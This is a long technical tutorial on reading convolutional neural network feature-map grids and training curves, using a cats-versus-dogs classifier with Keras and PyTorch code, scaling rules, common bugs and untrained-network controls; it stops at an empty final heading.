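# Inspecting convolutional networks with feature-map grids and training curves

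## What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that slides small grids of numbers over a picture and computes how well each patch matches them. It does this in layers, each working on the output of the one before, and ends with a probability for each class. The classes might be cat and dog, or a thousand kinds of object. A training procedure sets the numbers in the grids by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the final probabilities mostly agree with the labels. These networks began winning image-recognition competitions in 2011, and Geoffrey Hinton's group won the large ImageNet contest with one in 2012. According to the *Image classification* chapter of Deep Learning with Python, deep learning dominated computer vision by 2016.

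People usually check whether an image classifier learned anything by plotting its loss and accuracy against training time. These plots are called training curves. To see what it learned, they usually feed the network one picture and tile together images of what every part of a layer computed for it, which produces a feature-map grid. Both take a few lines of code, but they are hard to read without knowing which computation the numbers come from. A small cats-versus-dogs classifier from François Chollet's textbook, Deep Learning with Python (2025), is a convenient example because it has few enough parts to count.

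### One filter on a small image

Take a greyscale image five pixels wide and five tall, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The two left columns are black and the other three are white. Take also a filter (many texts say "kernel"), which is a grid of weights. This one is 3×3, with −1 in every cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column.

```
image            filter         output

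0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1
```

The network starts with the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the nine products. Each row contributes (−1×0) + (0×0) + (1×1) = 1, so the total is 3. One pixel to the right, the columns under the filter are 0, 1, 1, and the total is again 3. One pixel further, they are 1, 1, 1, so the −1 and the 1 cancel and the total is 0. The rows of the image are identical, so moving the filter down gives the same totals, and the output is a 3×3 map in which every row is 3, 3, 0. The map is smaller than the image because a 3×3 filter fits into a 5×5 image in only nine positions. Padding the image with a one-pixel border would keep the output at 5×5.

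A high number in the map marks a place where the image goes from dark to light, left to right. The 3 appears twice because the window straddles the edge in two positions. Real pixel values work the same way. Kira, in lecture slides at Georgia Tech, multiplies a patch with rows 200, 150, 150; 100, 50, 100; and 25, 25, 10 by a similar filter of opposite sign, with rows 1, 0, −1; 2, 0, −2; and 1, 0, −1. The rows give 50, 0 and 15, which makes 65. The network then adds a bias, a learned constant that belongs to the filter (zero in the small example above). In symbols, with x for the image, u for the filter and b for the bias:

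z[h, w] = Σᵢ Σⱼ u[i, j] · x[h+i, w+j] + b

In image processing, this sum is called cross-correlation, and "convolution" refers to a version that first flips the filter. Lecture notes from the University of Oslo (2021) show both formulas. Flipping the filter would change the result above to −3, −3, 0. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Networks*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the flip is useful for writing proofs and that many machine-learning libraries omit it but still call the operation convolution. Omitting the flip does not harm a trained network, since training can just as well arrive at the mirrored weights. However, a reader who runs the example through an image-processing routine that flips the filter will get the opposite sign.

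If the contrast is reversed, so that the columns of the image are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the same filter gives rows of −3, −3, 0. The next step in most convolutional networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero. It leaves the map for the original image unchanged and turns the map for the reversed image into all zeros. A zero after the ReLU can therefore come from either a uniform patch or a light-to-dark edge, and the map doesn't show which. To respond to light-to-dark edges as well, the network needs another filter with the signs swapped.

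The ReLU discards information, but it makes the network's depth useful by putting a nonlinear step between the sliding sums. Without that step, any number of stacked sliding sums would be equivalent to one larger sliding sum.

### From one filter to a stack of layers

A convolutional layer has many filters and runs each of them over its whole input. The output of one filter is a channel, and each number in it is an activation. A feature map is the two-dimensional array of activations that one channel produces for one image. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) uses "activation map" instead, and *Deep Learning with Python* also uses "feature map" for the whole stack of channels in a layer.

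The example network takes colour images of 180×180 pixels. A colour image has three channels (red, green, blue), so each filter in the first layer is a 3×3×3 block with 27 weights and a bias. The layer's 32 filters have 896 learned numbers in total. A filter in the second layer spans all 32 channels of the first, so it has 288 weights and a bias. Nobody can recognise a pattern by looking at a block like that, which is one reason people inspect the feature maps instead of the weights.

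Each filter uses the same weights at every position, which keeps the number of weights low. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Kira points out that for a 1024×1024 image, one such layer can have hundreds of millions of weights. Sharing weights also tends to improve accuracy. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the fully connected network in Deep Learning with Python classifies 97.8% of the test images correctly, and a basic convolutional network 99.1%.

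The example network has pooling layers between its convolutional layers to shrink the feature maps. Max pooling divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest activation in each block, so a 178×178 map becomes 89×89. If the size is odd, the last row and column are dropped, so the 3×3 map from the small example would shrink to a single activation of 3. Pooling has no weights to learn. It preserves strong responses but loses their exact positions within the blocks.

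Pooling also lets later layers respond to larger regions of the image. The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the region of the input image that can affect it, which is 3×3 pixels in the first layer. Neighbouring positions in a map are two input pixels apart after one pooling layer, four after two and eight after three, so each later 3×3 filter covers more of the image. The table lists the example's five convolutional layers, with receptive fields calculated from the filter and pooling sizes.

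| Convolutional layer | Feature-map size | Channels | Weights and biases | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178×178 | 32 | 896 | 3×3 pixels |
| 2 | 87×87 | 64 | 18,496 | 8×8 |
| 3 | 41×41 | 128 | 73,856 | 18×18 |
| 4 | 18×18 | 256 | 295,168 | 38×38 |
| 5 | 7×7 | 512 | 1,180,160 | 78×78 |

Without pooling, five layers of 3×3 filters would have a receptive field of only 11×11 pixels, too small to cover a cat's ear in most photographs. With pooling, a position in the last layer covers about a fifth of the image's area. Wang and colleagues give the usual description, that early layers extract edges and other simple features and later layers extract more complex ones, such as car headlights. The receptive field limits how large a pattern a layer can respond to, but it does not determine which pattern.

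### From feature maps to a probability

After the fifth layer, the example network averages each 7×7 feature map into one number, which leaves 512 numbers for the whole image. This discards where in the image each channel responded and keeps only its average response. The final layer has 513 learned numbers, one weight for each average and a bias. It multiplies each average by its weight, then adds up the products and the bias. The total is a logit, a score that can be any real number.

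The network turns the logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Keras, the software library the book uses, numbers the class folders in alphabetical order, so p is the probability of "dog" and 1 − p is the probability of "cat".

Suppose there are only two channels, with averages 0.5 and 2.0, weights 1.2 and −0.7, and a bias of 0.1. The logit is 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −0.7, so the probability of "dog" is 0.33 and the network classifies the picture as a cat. The channel with the larger average activation lowers the probability of "dog" because its weight is negative.

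Networks with more than two classes usually compute one logit per class and apply the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

### Loss, accuracy and the training loop

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is. For classifiers that number is nearly always the cross-entropy loss. For N images, with pᵢ the probability that the network gives to the correct class of image i:

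loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

An image adds 0.01 to the sum if its correct class gets a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gets 0.5, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01. A confident mistake therefore increases the loss a lot. In the two-channel example, the loss is 0.40 if the picture shows a cat and 1.10 if it shows a dog.

Accuracy is the fraction of images that the network classifies correctly. With two classes, an image counts as correct when the network gives the right class a probability above one half, whether that is 0.51 or 0.99. The loss can therefore change a lot while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for nine images out of ten and 0.4 for the tenth. Accuracy is 90% and the loss is 0.19. If the probability for the tenth drops to 0.001, accuracy is still 90%, but the loss rises to 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 that a network would get by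 giving each class a probability of one half for every image.

Training minimises the loss rather than maximising accuracy because the loss changes smoothly when a weight changes, and accuracy does not. Deep Learning with Python illustrates this with one weight. The loss is 0.4 when the weight is 0.25, 0.5 when it is 0.3, and 0.6 when it is 0.35. The loss rises by about 2 per unit increase in the weight, so the weight should be reduced. The size of the reduction is this slope multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.3 to 0.28. If the rate is too low, training takes very many steps. If it is too high, the weights jump past the values that would have lowered the loss.

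Testing two values for each weight in turn would take about three million runs of the example network for a single step, as it has 1,569,089 weights and biases. An algorithm called backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and obtaining all the slopes in one pass. The full set of slopes is the gradient, and moving every weight a little against it is gradient descent:

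new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The example network uses Adam, a common variant that also takes earlier steps into account.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would be slow, so the procedure computes it on a small random group of images, called a batch. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. For 60,000 handwritten digits in batches of 128, an epoch is 469 steps. The cats-versus-dogs network has 2,000 training images. Deep Learning with Python gives its batch size as 32 in the text and 64 in the code, so an epoch is either 63 or 32 steps, a difference that doesn't show on a plot with epochs on the horizontal axis.

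### Training, validation and test sets

A network can overfit, doing well on the images it trained on and badly on others, so its progress must be measured on images outside the training set. The cats-versus-dogs example has 5,000 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. The software computes gradients only from the 2,000 pictures in the training set. After each epoch, it computes loss and accuracy on the 1,000 in the validation set without changing any weights. The remaining 2,000 form the test set, which is not used until the end.

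A separate test set is necessary because the validation images influence the network indirectly, even though they never touch the weights. People use the validation results to make choices, such as how many layers to have or when to stop training, and as Deep Learning with Python explains, each choice leaks a little information about the validation images into the network. After many rounds of tuning, the validation score overstates how well the network does on new images.

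The example has a small leak because the code keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. That network scores 78.6% on the test set. A second version, trained with random flips, rotations and zooms of the images and with some activations randomly switched off, scores 83.9%. Validation accuracy peaked a little higher in both cases, at around 80% and above 85%. Picking the best epoch from a noisy series biases validation accuracy upward, but with 1,000 validation images a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. Retraining from a different random initialization can also shift the test result by a few points.

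### One image at one moment, or many images over time

A feature-map grid is computed from one image and one setting of the weights, so a different picture, or the same picture one epoch later, gives a different grid. In the example network, the five convolutional layers alone produce about 1.8 million activations across 992 feature maps for one cat picture. A set of training curves has four numbers per epoch (loss and accuracy, each for the training and the validation set), or 200 numbers for a run of 50 epochs. Each number is an average over a thousand images or more, so it doesn't show the result for any individual image.

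*Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, opens by asking why a classifier reported a fridge in a picture of a truck. Answering that requires knowing which activations moved the logit for that picture, and through which weights. The feature-map grid shows the activations but not the weights. In the two-channel example, it would show one strong channel and one weak one, but not that the strong one counted against "dog". The training curves show neither activations nor weights. They would look the same for a network that tells cats from dogs by their faces and one that uses the sofa in the background, as long as both were equally accurate and equally confident.

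## How to make a grid of feature maps

A network normally discards its feature maps once the next layer has used them, so making a grid requires saving them, which takes about five lines of code. Most mistakes happen when loading the picture before this step or turning activations into colours afterwards.

### Preparing the picture

Deep Learning with Python uses a photograph of a cat that was not in the network's training data. A flipped or transposed map is easy to notice if the animal is off to one side.

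The picture has to be prepared in the same way as the training images. The cats-versus-dogs network takes an array of shape (1, 180, 180, 3), which means one picture, 180 pixels high and 180 wide, with three colour values from 0 to 255 for each pixel. The network's first layer divides those values by 255, so the loading code shouldn't. With other networks, the user has to scale the values. In *Pretrained VGG*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum about VGG-19 (an older 19-layer network), the code divides by 255, subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values, and divides the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

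Resizing is also part of preprocessing, and the textbook resizes its training images and its cat picture slightly differently. It loads the training images with a Keras function that reads whole folders, and the cat picture with `load_img`, which reads one file. According to Keras' *Image data loading*, the folder function resizes with bilinear interpolation by default, which blends neighbouring pixels, while `load_img` copies the nearest pixel. Copying leaves jagged edges in a shrunken photograph, and many first-layer filters respond to edges. Passing `interpolation="bilinear"` to `load_img` removes most of the difference, though perhaps not all. In *Why does tf.keras.utils.image_dataset_from_directory load images differently than other methods?*, a user reports different pixel values from the two functions even at the picture's original size. The safest choice is to load the picture with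 the same code that loaded the training images.

### Capturing the activations in Keras

Some layers behave differently in training and in use. Dropout switches off random activations only during training. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using a mean and a spread, which it computes from the current batch during training and takes from stored averages afterwards. The network therefore has to be in inference mode before anyone captures its feature maps. Keras switches to inference mode automatically when the user calls `predict()`, as a reply in *Get the intermediate layer output during training and testing* explains. In PyTorch, the user has to call `model.eval()`.

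Keras can build a second model that has the same input as the first but returns the output of every layer of interest. The second model shares its layers and weights with the first, so it needs no training. With `model` for the trained network and `picture` for the prepared array, the code is:

```python
wanted = (keras.layers.Conv2D, keras.layers.MaxPooling2D)
picked = [layer for layer in model.layers if isinstance(layer, wanted)]
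probe = keras.Model(model.input,
                    [layer.output for layer in picked] + [model.output])
*maps, p_dog = probe.predict(picture)
```

This follows the textbook's method but also returns the final probability, so that the prediction and the maps come from the same run. The list `maps` holds nine arrays, one for each convolutional and pooling layer:

| Layer | Feature-map size | Channels | Rows of 16 panels | Grid in pixels (height × width) |
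|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 178×178 | 32 | 2 | 357 × 2,863 |
| Pooling 1 | 89×89 | 32 | 2 | 179 × 1,439 |
| Convolution 2 | 87×87 | 64 | 4 | 351 × 1,407 |
| Pooling 2 | 43×43 | 64 | 4 | 175 × 703 |
| Convolution 3 | 41×41 | 128 | 8 | 335 × 671 |
| Pooling 3 | 20×20 | 128 | 8 | 167 × 335 |
| Convolution 4 | 18×18 | 256 | 16 | 303 × 303 |
| Pooling 4 | 9×9 | 256 | 16 | 159 × 159 |
| Convolution 5 | 7×7 | 512 | 32 | 255 × 127 |

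The last column allows for a one-pixel gap between panels.

One photograph of a cat gives 1,472 panels. Of these, 480 come from pooling layers and are coarser copies of the panels just before them. Anyone short of space can leave these out, though they show how much detail each pooling step loses.

### Capturing the activations in PyTorch

PyTorch users usually do this with a forward hook, a function that PyTorch runs each time a given part of the network (a "module") has computed its output. This code stores the output of every convolutional layer:

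```python
maps = {}

def keep(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        maps[name] = output.detach().clone()
    return hook

handles = [m.register_forward_hook(keep(name))
           for name, m in model.named_modules()
           if isinstance(m, torch.nn.Conv2d)]
model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(picture)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

`detach()` separates the stored map from the records PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. `clone()` copies the map to protect it from being overwritten, a problem described below. The last two lines remove the hooks, which would otherwise run on every later image.

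PyTorch's *Feature Extraction in TorchVision using Torch FX* (2021) describes some limits of hooks. They attach only to modules, so they can't attach to a ReLU written as a plain function call. The network also runs to the end even if the user only wants the first layer's output.

A module that the network uses more than once causes a different problem. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, each block applies the same ReLU module three times. PyTorch runs a forward hook after every forward computation (*torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*), so a hook on that module runs three times per picture. If the hook stores its results under the module's name, as above, only the third result remains.

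The alternative is `create_feature_extractor`, a function in PyTorch's image library, torchvision. It steps through the model's code with a stand-in for a real input and lists every operation as a named node. It returns a new model that outputs the nodes the user chose and skips everything after them. Each use of a repeated layer gets its own name, so the third ReLU in the last block of ResNet-50 is `layer4.2.relu_2`.

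Users can shorten that name to `layer4`, which selects the last operation in that part of the network. PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* advises care with this shortcut, because the last operation isn't always the output the user wants. The list of nodes can differ between training and inference mode, and PyTorch's *create_feature_extractor* describes a warning for that case. The function fails on networks whose sequence of operations depends on the input, but hooks still work on them.

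### What the textbook's scaling rule does

An activation can be any number, and a picture needs shades within a fixed range. Deep Learning with Python scales each channel separately. With v for an activation, μ for the mean of its feature map and σ for the map's standard deviation, the rule is:

shade = 64 · (v − μ) / σ + 128, clipped to the range 0 to 255

An activation equal to the mean gets 128. Activations two or more standard deviations below the mean get 0, and those two or more above get 255. This brings out the spatial pattern in every channel, even weak ones, which is useful for a first look. But it removes information about how strongly each channel responded.

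Take a 9×9 map from the fourth pooling layer, and suppose that one of its 81 activations is a positive number a and the rest are zero. Then:

- μ = a/81
- σ = a·√80/81
- shade of the zeros: 128 − 64/√80 ≈ 120.8
- shade of the single activation: 128 + 64·√80 ≈ 700, clipped to 255

The activation a cancels out of both shades, so the panel shows the same single bright dot on a mid-tone background whether a is 0.001 or 100.

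The background is misleading too. Its activations are all zero, yet they get a shade of about 121, which is blue-green in the book's colour map and could easily be mistaken for a moderate response. When a channel is zero everywhere, σ is also zero, so the code skips the rule and leaves the whole panel at shade 0, the darkest purple. As a result, two channels that differ in one activation out of 81 look completely different. The gaps between panels also have shade 0, so an all-zero channel looks like a hole in the grid.

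The shade of zero also varies from panel to panel, so a given colour doesn't represent the same activation across the grid. If half the activations in a map share one positive value and the rest are zero, the zeros get a pixel value of 64. If four-fifths share one positive value, the zeros get 0, the same as in an all-zero channel.

Clipping also hides differences within a panel. In a 9×9 map with one activation of 20, one of 50 and zeros elsewhere, both peaks are more than three standard deviations above the mean, so both are clipped to 255.

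This is awkward for the last convolutional layer because the next step in the network averages each 7×7 map and passes on only that average, which the scaling rule begins by subtracting. Suppose one map has a single nonzero activation of 0.001 and another has a single nonzero activation of 100 in the same position. Their averages are about 0.00002 and about 2.04, but their panels are identical.

### Choosing a scale

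The main alternatives are to use one scale for a whole layer or to fix the scale in advance.

| Scale | Limits | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per channel | Each map's own mean and spread, or its own maximum | Where in the picture does this channel respond most? | How strong the response is |
| Per layer | One minimum and maximum for all maps in the layer | Which channels respond most strongly to this picture? | Patterns in weak channels |
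| Fixed | The same limits for every picture | Does a channel respond more to one picture than to another? | Differences beyond the limits |

Suppose three channels in a layer have peaks of 0.001, 20 and 100, and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives all three peaks a shade of 255. A per-layer scale from 0 to 100 gives them shades of 0, 51 and 255, so the weakest channel disappears. Suppose the second channel peaks at 20 again on another picture, but the highest activation in the layer is now 40. A per-layer scale gives the second channel's peak a shade of about 128 instead of 51, although the activation is the same. With a fixed scale from 0 to 100, the shade stays at 51.

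For the textbook's network, dividing each channel by its maximum is better than the textbook's own per-channel rule. Activations are never negative after the ReLU, so zero always gets shade 0. The panels still don't show how strong each channel's activations are, but you can easily print the maximum above each one.

With a per-layer colour scale, one outlying channel can make nearly the whole grid dark, for example if it peaks at 1,000 while the others stay below 10. Setting the upper limit at the 99th percentile of the layer's activations or using a logarithmic colour scale usually fixes this. For a fixed scale, the limits can come from a few hundred validation images, since a single image may be unusual.

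Torchvision's tiling function has an option for each of these. With `normalize=True`, it scales all the maps together by their overall minimum and maximum, according to PyTorch's *torchvision.utils*. Adding `scale_each=True` scales each map separately. PyTorch's *make_grid* also documents `value_range`, which sets fixed limits. The function takes a batch of images, so a layer's output of shape (1, 64, 87, 87) would be treated as one image with 64 colour channels. The user first has to reshape it to (64, 1, 87, 87), which is 64 greyscale images.

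Unless the user sets limits, Matplotlib rescales the values again, mapping the lowest value in an array to the bottom of the colour scale and the highest to the top. This is why the textbook's separate plot of the sixth channel in the first layer has different colours from the same map in the full grid. SciPy's *Common Errors* warns that automatic scaling causes problems when comparing two images, and recommends setting the limits `vmin` and `vmax` by hand.

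### Before or after the ReLU, and in which colours

In the textbook's network, the ReLU is part of each convolutional layer, so the captured maps have no negative values. In PyTorch, the convolution and the ReLU are usually separate modules, so a hook on the convolution captures the values before the ReLU.

The next layer receives the values after the ReLU, so these are the natural choice for showing what the network uses. The values before the ReLU can explain an empty panel, because they distinguish a reversed edge (−3 in the 5×5 example) from a uniform patch (0). They also distinguish a channel that stays just below zero over the whole picture from one that stays at −50. The simplest way to get these earlier values in Keras is to write the ReLU as a separate layer when building the network.

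For feature maps taken after the ReLU, a colour map that goes steadily from dark to light works well, such as greyscale or viridis. For those taken before the ReLU, two hues that meet at a neutral colour work better. The limits should be equally far from zero so that the neutral colour means zero. Rainbow colour maps are a poor choice because their bright bands look like edges that aren't in the data.

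Plotting software also resizes the maps to fit the figure. The textbook's code gives each panel at most about an inch, whichever layer it comes from. At 100 dots per inch, a 178×178 map from the first layer loses nearly half its resolution in each direction, so that layer's grid needs a larger figure or more dots per inch. A 7×7 map is enlarged into 49 large squares. For enlarged maps, Matplotlib's *Interpolations for imshow* recommends the "nearest" setting, which keeps the squares. Smoothing makes a more attractive picture, but it adds curved blobs that the layer didn't compute.

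### Tiling and labelling

The order of the panels has no meaning, so neighbouring panels are no more closely related than distant ones. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that shows every layer of a network live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. The tool tiles the 256 maps of the fifth convolutional layer, each 13×13, into 16 rows of 16, and the paper describes this arrangement as arbitrary.

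The function below places the maps of one layer in rows of 16. It doesn't rescale the activations, so the plotting command sets the color scale. It fills the gaps with NaN ("not a number"), which Matplotlib leaves blank, so an all-zero channel appears as a dark panel distinct from the gaps.

```python
def tile(layer, per_row=16):
    height, width, n = layer.shape
    rows = -(-n // per_row)                  # division that rounds up
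    canvas = np.full((rows * (height + 1) - 1,
                      per_row * (width + 1) - 1), np.nan)
    for i in range(n):
        r, c = divmod(i, per_row)
        y, x = r * (height + 1), c * (width + 1)
        canvas[y:y + height, x:x + width] = layer[:, :, i]
    return canvas

layer = maps[-1][0]                          # last layer, first picture
plt.imshow(tile(layer), vmin=0, vmax=layer.max(),
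           cmap="viridis", interpolation="nearest")
```

This code uses a per-layer scale. Dividing `layer` by `np.maximum(layer.max(axis=(0, 1)), 1e-8)` before plotting and setting `vmax=1` gives a per-channel scale. The `1e-8` prevents division by zero. Replacing `layer.max()` with a number in the original code gives a fixed scale.

In this layout, the panel in row r and column c shows channel 16r + c, counting from zero, so the textbook's "sixth channel" is number 5. The textbook's tiling code uses the same order, but confusingly, its variable `col` counts rows and `row` counts columns.

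The textbook labels each grid with only the layer's name. This isn't quite enough, because Keras numbers layers in the order a session creates them, so the first convolutional layer in the book's printout is named `conv2d_11`. A useful label also gives the layer's position in the network, the picture, the limits of the scale, whether the values come from before or after the ReLU, and which saved copy of the network produced them. The saved copy matters because training starts from random weights, so channel 5 in one trained copy has no particular relation to channel 5 in another.

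### Faults and their signs

A grid can look convincing when the code is wrong, and per-channel scaling makes this more likely.

**Wrong preprocessing.** The textbook's network divides pixels by 255, so if they have already been divided by 255, a pixel of 200 becomes 0.003 instead of 0.78 and the network receives an almost black picture. In the first layer, the part of each sum that depends on the picture shrinks by a factor of 255, but the bias stays the same. Channels with a clearly negative bias go blank. Channels with a positive bias still carry a faint copy of the picture, which the textbook's scaling rule stretches back to full contrast, so the first grid may look fine. A better sign of the mistake is that the final probability barely changes from one picture to the next. Running the test images through the same loading code is a stronger check, since the accuracy should be near the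 known 83.9% if the preprocessing is right.

Swapped colour channels are harder to notice. OpenCV, a popular image library, loads the channels in the order blue, green, red, but most networks take red first. Plotting the prepared array itself as the first panel makes this mistake obvious.

Leaving the textbook's network in training mode would change the probability but not the grid, because its only dropout layer comes after every captured layer and it has no batch normalisation. In a network with dropout before a captured layer, the maps differ each time the same picture goes through. Batch normalisation gives the same maps each time if the picture is alone in its batch, so repeating the run does not reveal the mistake. Adding other pictures to the batch does, because the maps for the first picture then change. Batch normalisation in training mode also updates its stored averages, so each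 capture changes the network slightly.

**In-place ReLU.** Many PyTorch networks use an in-place ReLU, which saves memory by writing its results over its input. If a hook stored that input without copying it, the ReLU then changes every negative value in the stored map to zero. In *Pretrained VGG*, a user found that the minimum output of a batch normalisation layer was exactly 0. The user in *Forward hooks on sequential nodes giving same output* confirmed the same problem by computing the batch normalisation by hand, which gave negative values. That user had called `detach()`, but a detached tensor still shares its memory with the original (PyTorch, *torch.Tensor.detach*).

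The same fault puzzled a user of AlexNet in *Layer's output is inconsistent with next layer's input_value*. The difference can be too small to see in a grid. In *Seeing inconsistent behaviors with register_forward_hook with pretrained networks*, a user got means of 0.7511 and 0.7456 from the first layer of VGG-16, depending on whether a ReLU ran after it. A minimum of exactly zero in a map from before the ReLU is a sign of the fault. Forum replies suggest replacing the in-place ReLUs with ordinary ones. Calling `clone()` in the hook is simpler, and it also protects against other operations that overwrite their input.

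Plotting code can also overwrite data. *Torchvision.utils.save_image modifed the input tensor in place* reports that saving a picture rescaled the original array, which would distort any later measurement of it.

**Constant channels.** The textbook's code divides a map by its standard deviation only if the map's sum is not zero. This protects all-zero channels, but a map with the value 0.3 everywhere passes the check and has a standard deviation of zero. The division then gives NaN, or infinity if rounding has left a small remainder, and the panel is one flat shade that depends on the computer. NumPy, which does the arithmetic, prints a warning about an invalid value or a division by zero. Checking the standard deviation instead of the sum avoids the problem.

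**Missing channels.** The textbook's code calculates the number of rows by dividing the number of channels by 16 and rounding down. This works for the textbook's network because every layer has a multiple of 16 channels. With 40 channels, the result is two rows, so the grid shows 32 panels and omits the last eight channels. The only sign of this error is that the number of panels doesn't match the model summary. With eight channels, the result is zero rows, and the program stops with an error about a negative size.

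**Wrong channel order.** Keras normally puts the channels last, as in (1, 178, 178, 32), and PyTorch puts them first, as in (1, 32, 178, 178). Code written for one and used on the other takes a slice through all the channels instead of a single map. For example, using Keras indexing to select the sixth channel of that PyTorch array gives a 32×178 strip in which each row is one column of pixels from a different channel. The strip looks like noise or stripes, and the cat isn't visible.

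## How to read the grid, layer by layer

A trained network's grid usually changes in three ways from the first layer to the last. The early panels look like versions of the cat photograph with the outlines brightened. Later panels get coarser, until the cat is unrecognizable in a 7×7 map. More of the later panels are also blank. Deep Learning with Python reports this pattern for the cats-versus-dogs network. It interprets the first layer as a set of edge detectors that keeps almost all the information in the picture, later layers as encoding things like "cat ear" and "cat eye", and a blank panel as a sign that the filter's pattern isn't in the picture.

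Fleuret's *Looking at activations* shows similar maps from several other networks. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer's maps show clear edges, and the second layer's are already harder to interpret. In AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, some channels respond to edges and some to dark areas. The 152-layer ResNet produces blobs that might be parts of an object, but it is hard to tell what they encode. Fleuret explains that a network spreads its information over many channels, so a single channel usually has no clear meaning. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, add the more practical difficulty that a layer often has about a hundred filters, so one input gives many images to interpret.

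### Observation and inference

One grid can't establish what a channel detects. Deep Learning with Python says the sixth channel of the first layer appears to be a diagonal edge detector. That may well be right, but the map shows only that the channel has high activations along some diagonal contours of one cat. The channel might respond to diagonals in general, or to contours in any direction, if most of the strong contours in this photograph happen to be diagonal.

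A white disc on a black background separates these cases because its outline has an edge in every direction. A diagonal edge detector gives one or two bright arcs, and a channel that responds to all edges gives a ring. The filter with columns −1, 0 and 1 from the 5×5 example would give an arc on the left side of the disc, where the picture goes from dark to light.

Strictly speaking, later layers can't carry more information about the class than earlier ones, although the textbook also claims that they do. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so anything the fifth layer contains about the class was already in the first. That information can become easier for a simple classifier to use, and there is good evidence that it does. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted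 a linear classifier to the output of one layer at a time, using photographs from a different dataset, Caltech-101. Accuracy was 44.8% with the first layer, 66.2% with the second, 72.3% with the third, 76.6% with the fourth and 86.2% with the fifth. They also shifted, rotated and scaled pictures slightly, which changed the first layer's output dramatically and the top layer's much less.

These measurements support the textbook's account much better than the grid does, because a layer that had lost the useful information would also produce coarse, unrecognisable panels.

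The number of blank panels increases partly because later maps have fewer activations. A panel is blank only if every activation in it is zero, and a first-layer map has 31,684 activations while a last-layer map has 49. If each activation independently had a 95% chance of being zero, about 8% of the 7×7 maps would be blank, and practically none of the 178×178 maps. Real activations aren't independent, but the share of zeros is still a fairer measure of sparsity than the number of blank panels.

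Max pooling, by contrast, lowers the fraction of zeros, because a 2×2 block stays zero only if all four activations are zero. If each activation independently has a 60% chance of being zero, only about 13% are zero after pooling. It is therefore best to compare convolutional layers only with each other.

### The untrained control

An untrained control is the same network with random weights, shown the same picture. It reveals how much of the usual pattern comes from the architecture and how much from training. Keras can make one from the trained model, with `picked` and `picture` as in the earlier code:

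```python
control = keras.models.clone_model(model)   # same layers, new random weights
control_probe = keras.Model(
    control.input,
    [control.get_layer(layer.name).output for layer in picked])
control_maps = control_probe.predict(picture)
```

The control's later panels are as coarse as the trained network's, because pooling shrinks the maps from 178×178 to 7×7 regardless of the weights.

The early panels can also show edges. Here is a filter with nine arbitrary weights and its output on the 5×5 image from the first section, in which two black columns meet three white ones:

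```
filter              output

 0.2 -0.5  0.4      0.8  0  0.4
-0.3  0.1  0.6      0.8  0  0.4
 0.5 -0.4 -0.2      0.8  0  0.4
```

The highest activations are again at the edge, although nobody trained this filter to find edges.

A short calculation gives a rough idea of the control's whole first layer. Write each pixel in a patch as the patch's average brightness m plus a deviation d. With zero bias, which is the Keras default before training, the filter's output is:

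z = m · Σw + Σ(w · d)

When the weights are random and centred on zero, the ratio of the brightness part to the contrast part is typically about m divided by the typical deviation. In a smooth grey patch with an average of 0.5 and deviations of about 0.05, the brightness part is therefore about ten times larger. In about half of the filters, the weights have a positive sum and the panel is a slightly altered copy of the photograph. In the other half, the sum is negative, so the ReLU turns nearly everything to zero and the panel is almost blank. The exceptions are the roughly 8% of filters, or two or three out of 32, whose weights cancel closely enough for the contrast part to dominate. Their panels show mostly outlines. Outlines also appear in many of the copies, because the deviations at sharp edges are as large as the brightness itself. Strongly coloured areas may not follow this pattern,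 since a filter's weights can have a positive sum for red and a negative sum for blue.

So neither a recognisable cat, nor visible outlines, nor a number of blank panels is evidence that the network learned anything.

In the control's first layer, mostly the same panels should be blank for every picture, because they depend on the sums of the weights. If training has made the channels selective, different pictures should leave different panels blank. The non-blank maps of an untrained ReLU network also tend to be dense and blobby, while those of a trained network are usually sparser and more localised. Two or three random copies are better than one, since any single copy may be unusual. The trained grid and the control need the same type of scale.

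For the first layer, a stricter control is to shuffle the trained weights within each filter, separately for red, green and blue. This changes only the spatial arrangement of the weights, so the bias and the response to uniform patches stay the same. If a panel looks the same afterwards, the arrangement had little effect on it.

### How loosely a bright cell locates its cause

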